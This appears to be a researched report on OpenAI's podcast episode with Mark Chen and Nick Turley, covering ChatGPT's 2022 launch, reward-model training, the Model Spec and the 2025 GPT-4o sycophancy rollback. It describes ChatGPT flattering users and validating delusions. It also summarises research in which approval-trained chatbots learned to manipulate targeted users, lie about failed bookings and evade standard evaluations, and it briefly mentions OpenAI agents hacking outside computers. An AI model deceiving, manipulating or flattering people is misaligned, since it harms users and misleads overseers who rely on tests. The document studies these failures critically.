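# The OpenAI Podcast, Episode 2: Mark Chen and Nick Turley on ChatGPT's Origins

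## The episode, its speakers and how ChatGPT's behaviour is shaped

*The OpenAI Podcast* is a series of interviews that OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, records with its own staff. OpenAI (2025) released the 67-minute second episode, *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI*, on 1 July 2025. The host, Andrew Mayne, talks with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Nick Turley, who was then head of ChatGPT. Much of the conversation concerns the chatbot's launch in November 2022, an April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew because it made ChatGPT flatter people, the way the company decides how its models should behave, and its habit of releasing products early and correcting them later.

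Chen's title was just "member of technical staff" when ChatGPT came out, and he says he joined OpenAI as a resident (a kind of trainee researcher) without much formal training in AI. He was still chief research officer in September 2026, when Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised an interview in which he defended the company's safety record after its AI agents had hacked into outside computers. OpenAI moved Turley to its enterprise division in May 2026, in a reshuffle that put the company's president, Greg Brockman, in charge of product strategy, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*, which relays reporting by Wired.

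Mayne is a former OpenAI employee. He recalls in the episode that he got early access to GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, and made weekly videos about what it could do until the company, which then had about 150 people, hired him. In a short newsletter post, *My interview with the team who made ChatGPT*, he calls his two guests "really great guys who were fun to work with".

### The episode as evidence

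OpenAI bills the series as "honest, long-form conversations" with people inside the company. The conversations may well be honest, but OpenAI owns the channel, both guests worked there, and Mayne, who asks the questions, is an old colleague. The exchange about flattery reflects these ties. Mayne jokes that he had no problem with a chatbot telling him he was the most handsome person in the world. After Chen explains the cause and praises the company's response, Mayne praises how quickly an OpenAI employee explained the problem in public, but he never asks why the company's tests had missed it.

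The other weakness is that the guests rely on memory. They describe events from two years and seven months earlier without documents, and they admit to gaps. Turley says ChatGPT's name was decided "roughly" the night before launch, then says it could have been the day before, because the period was "kind of a blur". Chen begins a story about the final night of testing with "my recollection".

The episode is still useful. Chen can speak first-hand about the research and Turley about the product, and they volunteer some unflattering facts about OpenAI. Colleagues disagreed about whether ChatGPT was ready, and the site kept going down once people started using it. Such admissions deserve more trust than Turley's assurance that OpenAI has "the right fundamental incentives", which one would expect an executive to say on a company podcast whether or not it was true.

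The exact wording is also uncertain because the available transcripts disagree. Where Turley discusses the internal argument over the launch, the Metacast transcript has "the Condor AC" and the CEOInterviews.AI transcript has "the conspiracy". He presumably said "controversy".

Much of the episode covers subjects other than ChatGPT's origins. Chen says users often ask for memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT carry details from one conversation to the next. Turley predicts that ChatGPT will be people's "most valuable account" within a year or two, and gives this as his reason for putting a temporary chat mode on the home screen. Both were surprised by the success of ImageGen, the image generator. Turley remembers 5% of India's internet users trying it over one weekend, and Chen attributes its appeal to producing the right picture on the first attempt instead of making people choose from a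 grid. They describe Codex as a coding tool that a programmer can give a whole feature or bug fix and leave to work. Some staff were already using it to produce hundreds of code changes a day. In hiring, Turley looks for curiosity and Chen for agency, by which he means finding a problem that nobody is fixing and fixing it. In medicine, they expect AI to help mainly people who would otherwise not see a doctor, though they concede that somebody has to prove the models are good enough. Chen expected OpenAI's models to contribute to more research results over the following 12 to 18 months. He had already seen physics papers for which researchers gave sub-problems to o3, a model built to reason at length before it answers.

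Press coverage mostly passed over this and focused on the name. ChatGPT was going to be called "Chat with GPT-3.5", after its underlying language model. Windows Central's *OpenAI almost shipped ChatGPT with a different name* reported that anecdote, crediting Business Insider, then gave traffic figures for ChatGPT and Microsoft's rival Copilot. Mayne's newsletter post also used the discarded name as its hook. CEOInterviews.AI lists about 124,000 views for the episode, but substantive commentary on it is scarce.

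Most outside criticism responds to versions of these claims that OpenAI made outside the podcast. Two months before the episode, Fortune's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix for chatbots that are too eager to please. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation of the flattery problem "relatively thin" and likened its second to a good engineering post-mortem. Four weeks after the episode, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compared OpenAI's public statements about the problem with its actions. The sharpest contrast with the podcast comes from Nathan Lambert, who trains models at the Allen Institute. In ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War*, he discusses why OpenAI is drifting towards "engagement farming", whereas Turley had told Mayne that time spent in ChatGPT is "very much not the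 thing we optimize for".

### From base model to chatbot

To judge such claims, it helps to know what OpenAI can actually adjust. Chen and Turley describe some of the machinery. The fullest companion to their account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post from 2 May 2025 in which the company set out how it trains and updates the model. (Sycophancy is the field's word for a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or of their interests.)

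The process begins with pretraining, which adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, known as weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", though Chen says half of OpenAI's own researchers get this wrong. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal about language and the world but does not reliably answer questions. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions.

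OpenAI then trains the base model further on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning. The model learns what a helpful reply looks like by imitating these examples, and from then on it behaves recognisably like an assistant.

Nobody can write an example answer for everything a user might type, so OpenAI supplements imitation with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model receives a prompt and writes several responses, which other systems score. The training software then changes the model's weights so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. This process repeats over many prompts. When the scores derive from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Since people cannot read every response,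 developers usually train a separate model, called a reward model, to score responses by predicting how people would rate them. Chen says OpenAI uses a "very complicated mix" of reward models, and that the feedback behind them includes ChatGPT's thumbs-up button.

The mix matters a great deal. OpenAI lists some of the questions its reward signals try to capture: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules, and whether users like them. These can pull in different directions, and the company says that their relative weighting shapes the behaviour that comes out at the end. The simplest way to picture this is as a weighted sum:

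total score = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + …

Suppose a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model tries two replies. One patiently explains the evidence and scores 0.9 for accuracy but only 0.4 for how much the user will like it. The other praises the user's independent thinking and scores 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 for liking. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and liking 0.3, the honest reply wins by 0.75 to 0.41. With the weights swapped, the flattering reply wins by 0.69 to 0.55. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's real system is surely more complicated, but there too a slightly wrong balance is enough for training to produce a model that flatters people, even if nobody tells it to.

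OpenAI also repeats much of this work. Between May 2024 and the end of April 2025, it made five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, each with a new round of training on top of the base model. Engineers often tested many small changes one at a time and then combined them. Even if each change looks harmless, together they can change the model's personality.

The system prompt, by contrast, is a set of instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the user's message. It doesn't change the weights, so it is quick to edit. When OpenAI realised in April 2025 that its new model was fawning on people, it edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. It began restoring the old model on the Monday, which took around 24 hours. When Mayne takes the guests to be talking only about the system prompt, Turley corrects him, saying that it is one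 way to steer a model but that the steering "goes much deeper".

### The Model Spec and the user who is wrong

Turley and Chen are referring to the Model Spec, a long public document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in many situations. OpenAI's post of 2 May describes two uses of the Spec, both less direct than having the chatbot look up rules in it. During training, agreement with the Spec is one of the things that reward signals measure, so the document influences which answers score well. Before a release, experienced staff who know the Spec well talk to the new model to judge whether it follows the document. A rule in the Spec changes ChatGPT only as far as the training signals capture it, and testers catch a lapse only if it comes up in conversation. OpenAI concedes that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that strong tests have to back them up. It had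 extensive tests for safety and for which instructions take priority, but was less confident about other areas.

Chen's example of what the Spec has to settle is whether the model should reject a user's factually wrong belief outright or work with the user on "figuring out what's true together". He says OpenAI chose the second, and that this was one of many subtle decisions that took a lot of time. He gives no argument for the choice, but one could be that people often stop listening when they are flatly contradicted, and that a model that is sometimes wrong has reason to show its working. One objection is that a joint search for the truth can make a settled question look open.

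Much therefore depends on what "together" permits. The written rules are firmer here than Chen's summary, because the Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, according to OpenAI's May post. Under both principles, the model may be gentle about how it gets to the facts, but it may not end up agreeing that the Earth is flat to keep the user happy. The principles don't settle whether the model should press on or let the matter go when the user hears the evidence and still disagrees. Mayne asks roughly this about a flat-Earther, then raises the harder case of religion. Turley doesn't pick a side. He answers that reasonable people disagree about such cases and that OpenAI will sometimes get them wrong, but that it can be open about its approach and let users customise the model.

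He does offer a way of using the Spec, which amounts to a test for any answer that strikes a user as odd:

- The answer breaks the Spec. Then it is a bug, and OpenAI should fix the model.
- The answer follows the Spec. Then the model is doing what OpenAI wanted, and a user who objects knows "who to criticize and who to yell at".
- The Spec is too vague to decide the matter. Then OpenAI should make it more specific.

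Under this test, a reply that congratulates the flat-Earther on his discovery is a bug, while one that patiently explains the evidence follows policy. Anyone who would prefer a blunt "no" disagrees with the Spec itself. The Spec may not cover how many times the model should repeat itself before dropping the subject. Without published rules, an outsider could only guess whether OpenAI had intended any of these replies.

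Still, the test only sorts complaints, so it depends on a user first noticing a problem. People who are being flattered are badly placed to notice it. The test also works less well if the model is following instructions that outsiders cannot read. Turley tells Mayne that he is "not a fan" of "secret system messages".

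## The 2022 launch: the speakers' memories, reporting and sworn testimony

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Chen and Turley tell the story in the first ten minutes of the episode, mostly for laughs. Other insiders have told it too, some to reporters within a few months of the launch and some under oath. Most of what the two men say holds up, but they don't mention the rivals OpenAI was worried about or the board of directors, which learned of the launch from Twitter.

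### The launch as Chen and Turley remember it

Developers had been using GPT-3.5, the model inside ChatGPT, for months before the launch. Mayne recalls that, judging by test scores, ChatGPT looked like "the same thing" with an interface that needed less careful prompting.

Turley says the team was determined to keep the product small. It left out chat history even though it thought users would want it, and that was the first thing users asked for. Some colleagues wondered whether two more weeks of training would produce a better model. Turley is glad they didn't wait, because the feedback was so useful, and he says the approaching holidays gave them a natural deadline.

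Chen says that the night before the launch, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever asked the model ten tough questions and got acceptable answers to perhaps five. That left "a real decision" about whether to release it. Chen thinks people who build these models get used to each new ability so fast that they can't see it as a newcomer would. Turley thinks the incident shows the need for "contact with reality".

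Turley's first thought on launch day was that the dashboard counting users must be broken. On day two he attributed the numbers to Japanese Reddit users and wondered if it was a local craze. By day three he thought ChatGPT was going viral but would surely fade, and by day four he thought it would change the world. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took longer to be convinced. Mayne remembers him telling the company Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that the excitement would die down.

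Meanwhile OpenAI ran out of database connections and GPUs, the chips that run the model. Some of its suppliers also began limiting its requests. Engineers got through the winter break by putting up an error page, nicknamed the "fail whale", with a poem about the outage that Turley thinks GPT-3 wrote.

### How much other accounts confirm

Five weeks later, in the *Nick Turley* episode of Lenny's Podcast, Turley gave Lenny Rachitsky a longer account that starts much earlier. OpenAI already sold developers access to its models, but every change to a model risked breaking their apps, and the company heard users' reactions second-hand. So around the time GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI gathered enthusiasts for a hackathon to see what it might offer the public directly. They built specialised tools, including a bot that joined meetings and a coding assistant, but testers kept wanting to use them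 for everything else. After a couple of months the volunteers, one of them a supercomputing engineer who had once built an iPhone app, gave up on specialised tools and decided to ship something open-ended. They released it ten days later.

Turley, joking about how late the team chose the name, told Mayne that weeks before the launch "we hadn't started on the project yet, I think". Taken literally, the remark is wrong. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), based on interviews with Turley and three colleagues, traces the chatbot to December 2021 and WebGPT, an OpenAI tool that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team later put a similar conversational interface on GPT-3.5 and gave the prototype to about 50 friends and relatives. Roughly a tenth used it every day, and two, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

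The researcher Christina Kim told The Verge that much of the system existed by the time OpenAI chose a launch date, but that nobody had tested its security. The team cancelled Thanksgiving and spent much of the last two weeks on red teaming, attacking its own system to find out how others could misuse it. Turning the working prototype into a public website took ten days, but Turley told Rachitsky that the research behind it took far longer.

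The earliest detailed account of that sprint is a New York Times column by Kevin Roose from 3 February 2023. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprints it in full. Current and former employees, who asked for anonymity, told Roose that in mid-November an executive announced that OpenAI would release a free chatbot in two weeks, and that the company released it 13 days later. Turley's count of ten days may start from a later meeting.

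The accounts differ more on who made the decision. Turley told Rachitsky that he pushed for the ten-day deadline himself. Kim and her colleague Liam Fedus told The Verge that John Schulman, another co-founder, made the final decision, and that Altman also favoured an early release. Roose's sources credited "top executives". These versions can all be partly true, since people tend to remember the meetings they were in.

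Roose's column also supports part of the story about the name. More than two years before Turley told the story to Mayne, Roose's sources said the executive had announced the product as "Chat with GPT-3.5". The account of the switch to "ChatGPT" on roughly the last night comes from Turley. He also told it to Rachitsky, explaining that the team had wanted a nerdy name because it was launching a research demo, but that interview doesn't independently confirm his account.

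The claim that expectations were low has the strongest support, because some of the evidence dates from launch day, before anyone knew the outcome. Altman called ChatGPT "an early demo" and "very much a research release" in his announcement, reproduced in Willison (2025). In its launch post, OpenAI offered it free as a research preview to learn about its strengths and weaknesses. Brockman told Forbes a few months later, "None of us were that enamored by it."

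The Verge describes an internal poll in which most employees predicted between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and colleagues dismissed a suggestion of a million as wildly optimistic. The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2023) quoted, reported that the highest guess in a staff betting pool on first-week users was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

Two insiders told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months. An estimate of 100 million was already circulating from SimilarWeb, which estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, thought the insiders' figure was much more reliable. OpenAI wasn't eager to advertise its numbers. When Brockman tweeted in December that ChatGPT had two million users, Altman asked him to delete the post, according to two people who saw the exchange.

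The outages are just as well supported. Kim remembers dashboards that were "always red", and says users in Japan crashed the site within hours of launch, while the researchers slept. That matches Turley's guess about Reddit to within a day. Roose was still reporting frequent outages in February 2023. Turley told Rachitsky that the $20 monthly subscription, announced the same week, began as a way to turn away less serious users.

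Chen is the only source for the story of Sutskever's ten questions. He calls it a "very famous story at OpenAI" and doesn't say he was in the room, so he may be repeating company folklore. He also hedges the score of five out of ten with a "maybe". Sutskever testified in court in May 2026, but *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports only his testimony about Altman's honesty and Elon Musk's wish for control. Schulman had settled the launch date two weeks before, which makes a serious debate on the final night slightly less likely, though OpenAI could still have pulled out. The doubts inside the company are well established, but the score is anecdotal.

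### Why OpenAI hurried

On OpenAI's podcast, the speakers give only two reasons for launching quickly, the wish for feedback and the holidays. Roose's sources confirm that executives wanted feedback, which they hoped would improve GPT-4. The sources also told him that some executives feared rivals would upstage OpenAI before it released GPT-4, which it had planned to do in early 2023 along with a few chatbots.

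Forbes reported, in a passage that Willison also quoted, that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on specialised tools. The company changed course in November, after those tools failed to catch on internally and products such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off an AI boom. This matches Turley's story of the meeting bot and the coding assistant, except that he doesn't mention a boom.

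OpenAI also had a reason to wait. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of criticism that it made up research, and some of Kim's colleagues wanted to hold back until they had something more polished.

Roose's anonymous sources have their own interests, and a reader can't check which executives were afraid of what. But they spoke two months after the launch, when memories were fresh and OpenAI was refusing to make anyone available for interview. I would believe them over a company podcast's silence on the subject, particularly since Mayne never asks about competitors and Turley may not have been in the executives' discussions. The omission matters because a company trying to beat a rival has a reason not to look too hard for problems. If it were releasing early only to learn, it could wait another two weeks when its tests turned up something worrying.

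The launch was so hasty that, according to the Atlantic report, many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise it had happened. This is compatible with the red teaming that Kim describes, since the launch team could test its product without telling everyone else who worked on safety. Chen and Turley don't mention the red teaming or the uninformed employees when they describe the launch.

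### What the board knew

Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University, was a member of the nonprofit board that oversaw OpenAI in 2022. She voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and left the board when he returned days later. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying in a May 2024 interview, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

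On 6 May 2026, a jury in the federal courthouse in Oakland heard Toner say the same under oath, in a video deposition played by Musk's lawyers. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had sued Altman, Brockman and the company for allegedly betraying its charitable mission. Toner said she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). This hadn't surprised her, because she was used to the board not being well informed, but it led her to think that Altman had little interest in helping the board do its job. *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports the same testimony. Local News Matters (2026) connected her complaint to "ChatGPT-4" instead, probably by mistake, since in 2024 Toner had named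 the November 2022 launch.

Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified in person that day. She said the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" that something so big had happened without any communication. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) dates the board's concern to when the company was preparing the release, which can't be right if directors learned of the release from social media. Lopatto, Peters and Field's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the board discussed the matter at a meeting, presumably after the release. A third former director, Tasha McCauley, also testified, about the decision to fire Altman.

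Witnesses who testify under oath and face cross-examination take a greater risk if they invent things, but they can still be biased or misremember events from three years earlier. Toner had fallen out with Altman. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, and his lawyers represented her. Robertson and colleagues noted that her answers often differed slightly from her earlier deposition. OpenAI's lawyer was sarcastic about her "long-lost memories". Toner is the better witness here, because she had made the claim publicly two years before the trial and Altman hadn't denied it when given the chance.

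Altman replied in 2024 that nobody had expected the "low-key" preview to take off. GPT-3.5 had already been available for about eight months, he said, and OpenAI had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan". *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, which includes his reply, accepts Toner's claim as true but doubts that it amounts to misconduct, because nobody has made public any rule or expectation that Altman broke. Mayne agreed, writing about a year before he hosted the podcast that ChatGPT was a safer version of a model that was already public and that he was "confused as to why this was such a big deal".

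This is a fair defence of the launch as it looked at the time, but it gives less support to the claim about the release plan. If Altman had been discussing the plan that Roose describes, to release GPT-4 and some chatbots in early 2023, then executives changed it in mid-November. A director who had listened carefully would then have been expecting the wrong product at the wrong time, and one email would have corrected that.

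Altman testified on 12 May. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and expressed regret for the "misunderstandings". He was talking about the breakdown that led to his firing, not specifically about ChatGPT's release.

On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued after the legal deadline for his claims. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The court therefore didn't need to decide what Altman owed the board in November 2022, though there is little dispute that he didn't tell the board about the launch in advance. Musk said he would appeal.

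## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback: OpenAI's reports, experiments and later investigations

OpenAI launched ChatGPT despite the doubts of some staff, and the launch succeeded. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that some of its own testers had doubts about, and had to withdraw it within days because it flattered users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that ChatGPT started calling its users geniuses. One of them, as a joke, proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential".

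### How approval turns into flattery

Chen says on OpenAI's podcast that OpenAI trains the model to earn more thumbs-ups, and that this sort of signal can make the model more sycophantic "if balanced incorrectly". Users may like hearing good things about themselves, but he doesn't think it serves them well in the long term.

A two-part version of the earlier weighted sum, again with invented numbers, shows where the balance tips:

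total = main + w × thumbs-up

Here "main" covers accuracy, helpfulness and whatever else OpenAI wants, "thumbs-up" is how much the user will probably like the reply, and w is the weight OpenAI gives to being liked. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on main and 0.4 on thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering reply is 0.2 lower on main and 0.5 higher on thumbs-up, so its total is higher once w exceeds 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. When w is 0.3, the honest reply totals 0.92 and the flattering one 0.87, but when w is 0.5, the totals are 1.00 and 1.05.

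Chen leaves out part of the company's diagnosis. In its report of 2 May 2025, OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, better use of memory and fresher training data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

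The same invented numbers show how this could happen. If engineers add the thumbs-up signal with a weight of 0.3, the honest reply still scores higher. If they instead halve the weight of the main score and leave thumbs-up out, the honest reply also scores higher, by 0.40 to 0.30. If they do both, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.57 to 0.52, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

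OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and gave no weights. It was also unsure about memory, which had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened generally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which staff examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

### The warnings before release

OpenAI published its first explanation, the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had ended up with answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, let more people test models before release and offer a choice of personalities. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the explanation "paper thin" in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* and thought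 it suggested that the company had learned little.

OpenAI is much more candid in its report of 2 May. It admits that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It also reports that its automated tests of the model's behaviour and of skills such as maths and coding had generally looked good. People seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. However, some expert testers said the update felt "slightly off".

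No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but flattery can also harm well-meaning ones. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI gave its users' approval more weight than its testers' unease and released the update, which it now says was "the wrong call".

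OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

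Both accounts could be true if the formal test results didn't include the Slack discussion. But over-the-top validation is sycophancy, whether or not the testers used that word. If the employees are right, OpenAI's report makes the warning sound vaguer than it was.

OpenAI says it didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, but Altman had announced it on X the day it came out, saying it "improved both intelligence and personality".

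On 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of even minor updates. Most importantly, it said it would treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. That rule could have stopped HH, but it still depends on someone at OpenAI deciding when testers' concerns are serious enough to block a model that users like.

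### How early OpenAI caught it

Chen tells Mayne that only "a small fraction of our power users" flagged the problem, that most people didn't notice it, and that OpenAI picked it up "fairly early". The first claim is plausible because Hill and Valentino-DeVries also say the complaints came from the company's most vocal users, and people in the A/B test had liked HH.

It isn't very reassuring, though, because people who enjoy flattery have no reason to report it. Small fractions also add up. In a sample of conversations that OpenAI analysed after August 2025, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 people. (The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms.)

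OpenAI responded early if one counts from the release of HH, which it began withdrawing three days after the release was complete. But the first signs of trouble had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received a run of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar".

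The rollback also didn't remove the problem. It restored GG, a version from late March that OpenAI described as more balanced. It presumably was more balanced than HH, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. When Chen praised the company's response on 1 July, GPT-4o was still the default model, and it remained so until August.

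Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people were hospitalized and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

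A list of cases can't show how many of these crises would have happened anyway, or which version of the model contributed to each one. Raine's conversations began before HH existed, so withdrawing HH could not have fully solved the problem. OpenAI caught the worst version within days but left a milder one in place for more than three months.

### What experiments add

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot to please its users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated each conversation positive or negative. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, then repeated both steps with more users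 until user satisfaction stopped rising.

They tried this in four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations. In one, users confided in a chatbot therapist about urges such as drug use, theft or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, users asked for help with a booking, but the tool failed where they couldn't see it, and the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. Harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training.

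In the therapy setting, the researchers then had 2% of users reward harmful encouragement and the rest prefer good advice. The chatbot learned to identify the 2% from clues in their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An A/B test like OpenAI's, which averages over many users, could also miss such a pattern.

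The remedies were disappointing. Adding ordinary safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but the booking assistant learned to talk people out of making bookings instead of lying about them.

This is good evidence that approval can teach a model to manipulate people, but it doesn't show how likely that was at OpenAI. The users were simulated and the chatbots were small (the largest, one of Google's Gemma-2 models, had 27 billion parameters). In the basic set-up, the training also rewarded only user approval, without the main score from the earlier formula to limit its effect.

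Myra Cheng and her colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon studied how sycophantic AI affects users in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. They first compared 11 leading models with humans and found that the models approved of users' past or planned actions 49% more often. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

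The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Half got a version told to treat their actions as reasonable and justified, and half got one told to treat them as unreasonable. After eight exchanges, the first group felt 25% more in the right than the second and was 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the two experiments with made-up conflicts, the equivalent groups felt 62% and 43% more in the right. Neither the tone of the answer (warm or mechanical) nor whether participants thought a person had written it significantly affected these judgements.

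In the live conversations, participants also rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions, even though the advice made them worse at resolving their quarrels. This helps explain how HH could do well in an A/B test, because thumbs-up ratings and return visits both measure whether people want more of the same kind of answer.

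Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison lacked a neutral chatbot, so some of the 25% difference may come from being criticised rather than from being flattered. Participants also reported only their intentions, and nobody checked whether they later apologised or came back.

The study also doesn't measure the April update. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update. In the live experiment, they used written instructions to make the model sycophantic, whereas HH became sycophantic through training. Neither research team could examine HH, so their work can't establish how strongly it flattered people, which part of the update was to blame or how many users it harmed. OpenAI is best placed to answer those questions, but its two reports include no figures from its A/B test.

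### Time spent, return visits and advertising

Turley responds that OpenAI has little reason to want people hooked. He tells Mayne that people use ChatGPT to get things done, such as writing an email they have been dreading, and that a better model lets them finish sooner. He says the company cares about long-term retention because "if you're coming back three months later, that clearly means we did something right".

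Turley may well be right that nobody at OpenAI was trying to maximise minutes, but he had championed other measures of engagement. He told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI hired a company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, which some colleagues found controversial. By April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to HH each day. Turley doesn't mention this measure in the episode, though it is much shorter-term than whether users return after three months.

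Even three-month retention doesn't show whether a product is useful or people have come to depend on it. OpenAI and researchers at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because lonely or distressed people use ChatGPT more, but even then, frequent visits are a poor sign that the product is helping them.

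OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company aims to help users "thrive and reach their goals" and tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Some of its decisions support her, since a company interested only in engagement would not have made them. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and challenged delusions more often, and ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions.

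In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This isn't a target for time spent either, but the message and memo show a conflict between safety and popularity inside the company, five months after OpenAI had promised to be more critical of its metrics.

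Turley's best argument was the business model. In August 2025, Heath asked him about people who overuse the chatbot, in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*. Turley replied that the product was free and that people who liked it could subscribe. "There's no other angle there," he said. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and people who see them are worth more to the company the more often they use the product. Turley had asked to be judged by his incentives, and they are now closer to those of the social media companies with which Mayne contrasted OpenAI, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI trains its models to hold people's attention.

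A flattering model can be hard to take away, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and some users wrote on Reddit that they had lost their only friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. Turley told Heath that he hadn't restored the model to boost usage, which was already growing well. He was surprised by how attached people were and called this attachment a side effect that OpenAI needed to study.

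In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that moved individual messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. Willison (2025) reproduced a statement from Turley that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. That is less open than Turley's dislike of "secret system messages" might suggest. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

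### The lawsuits

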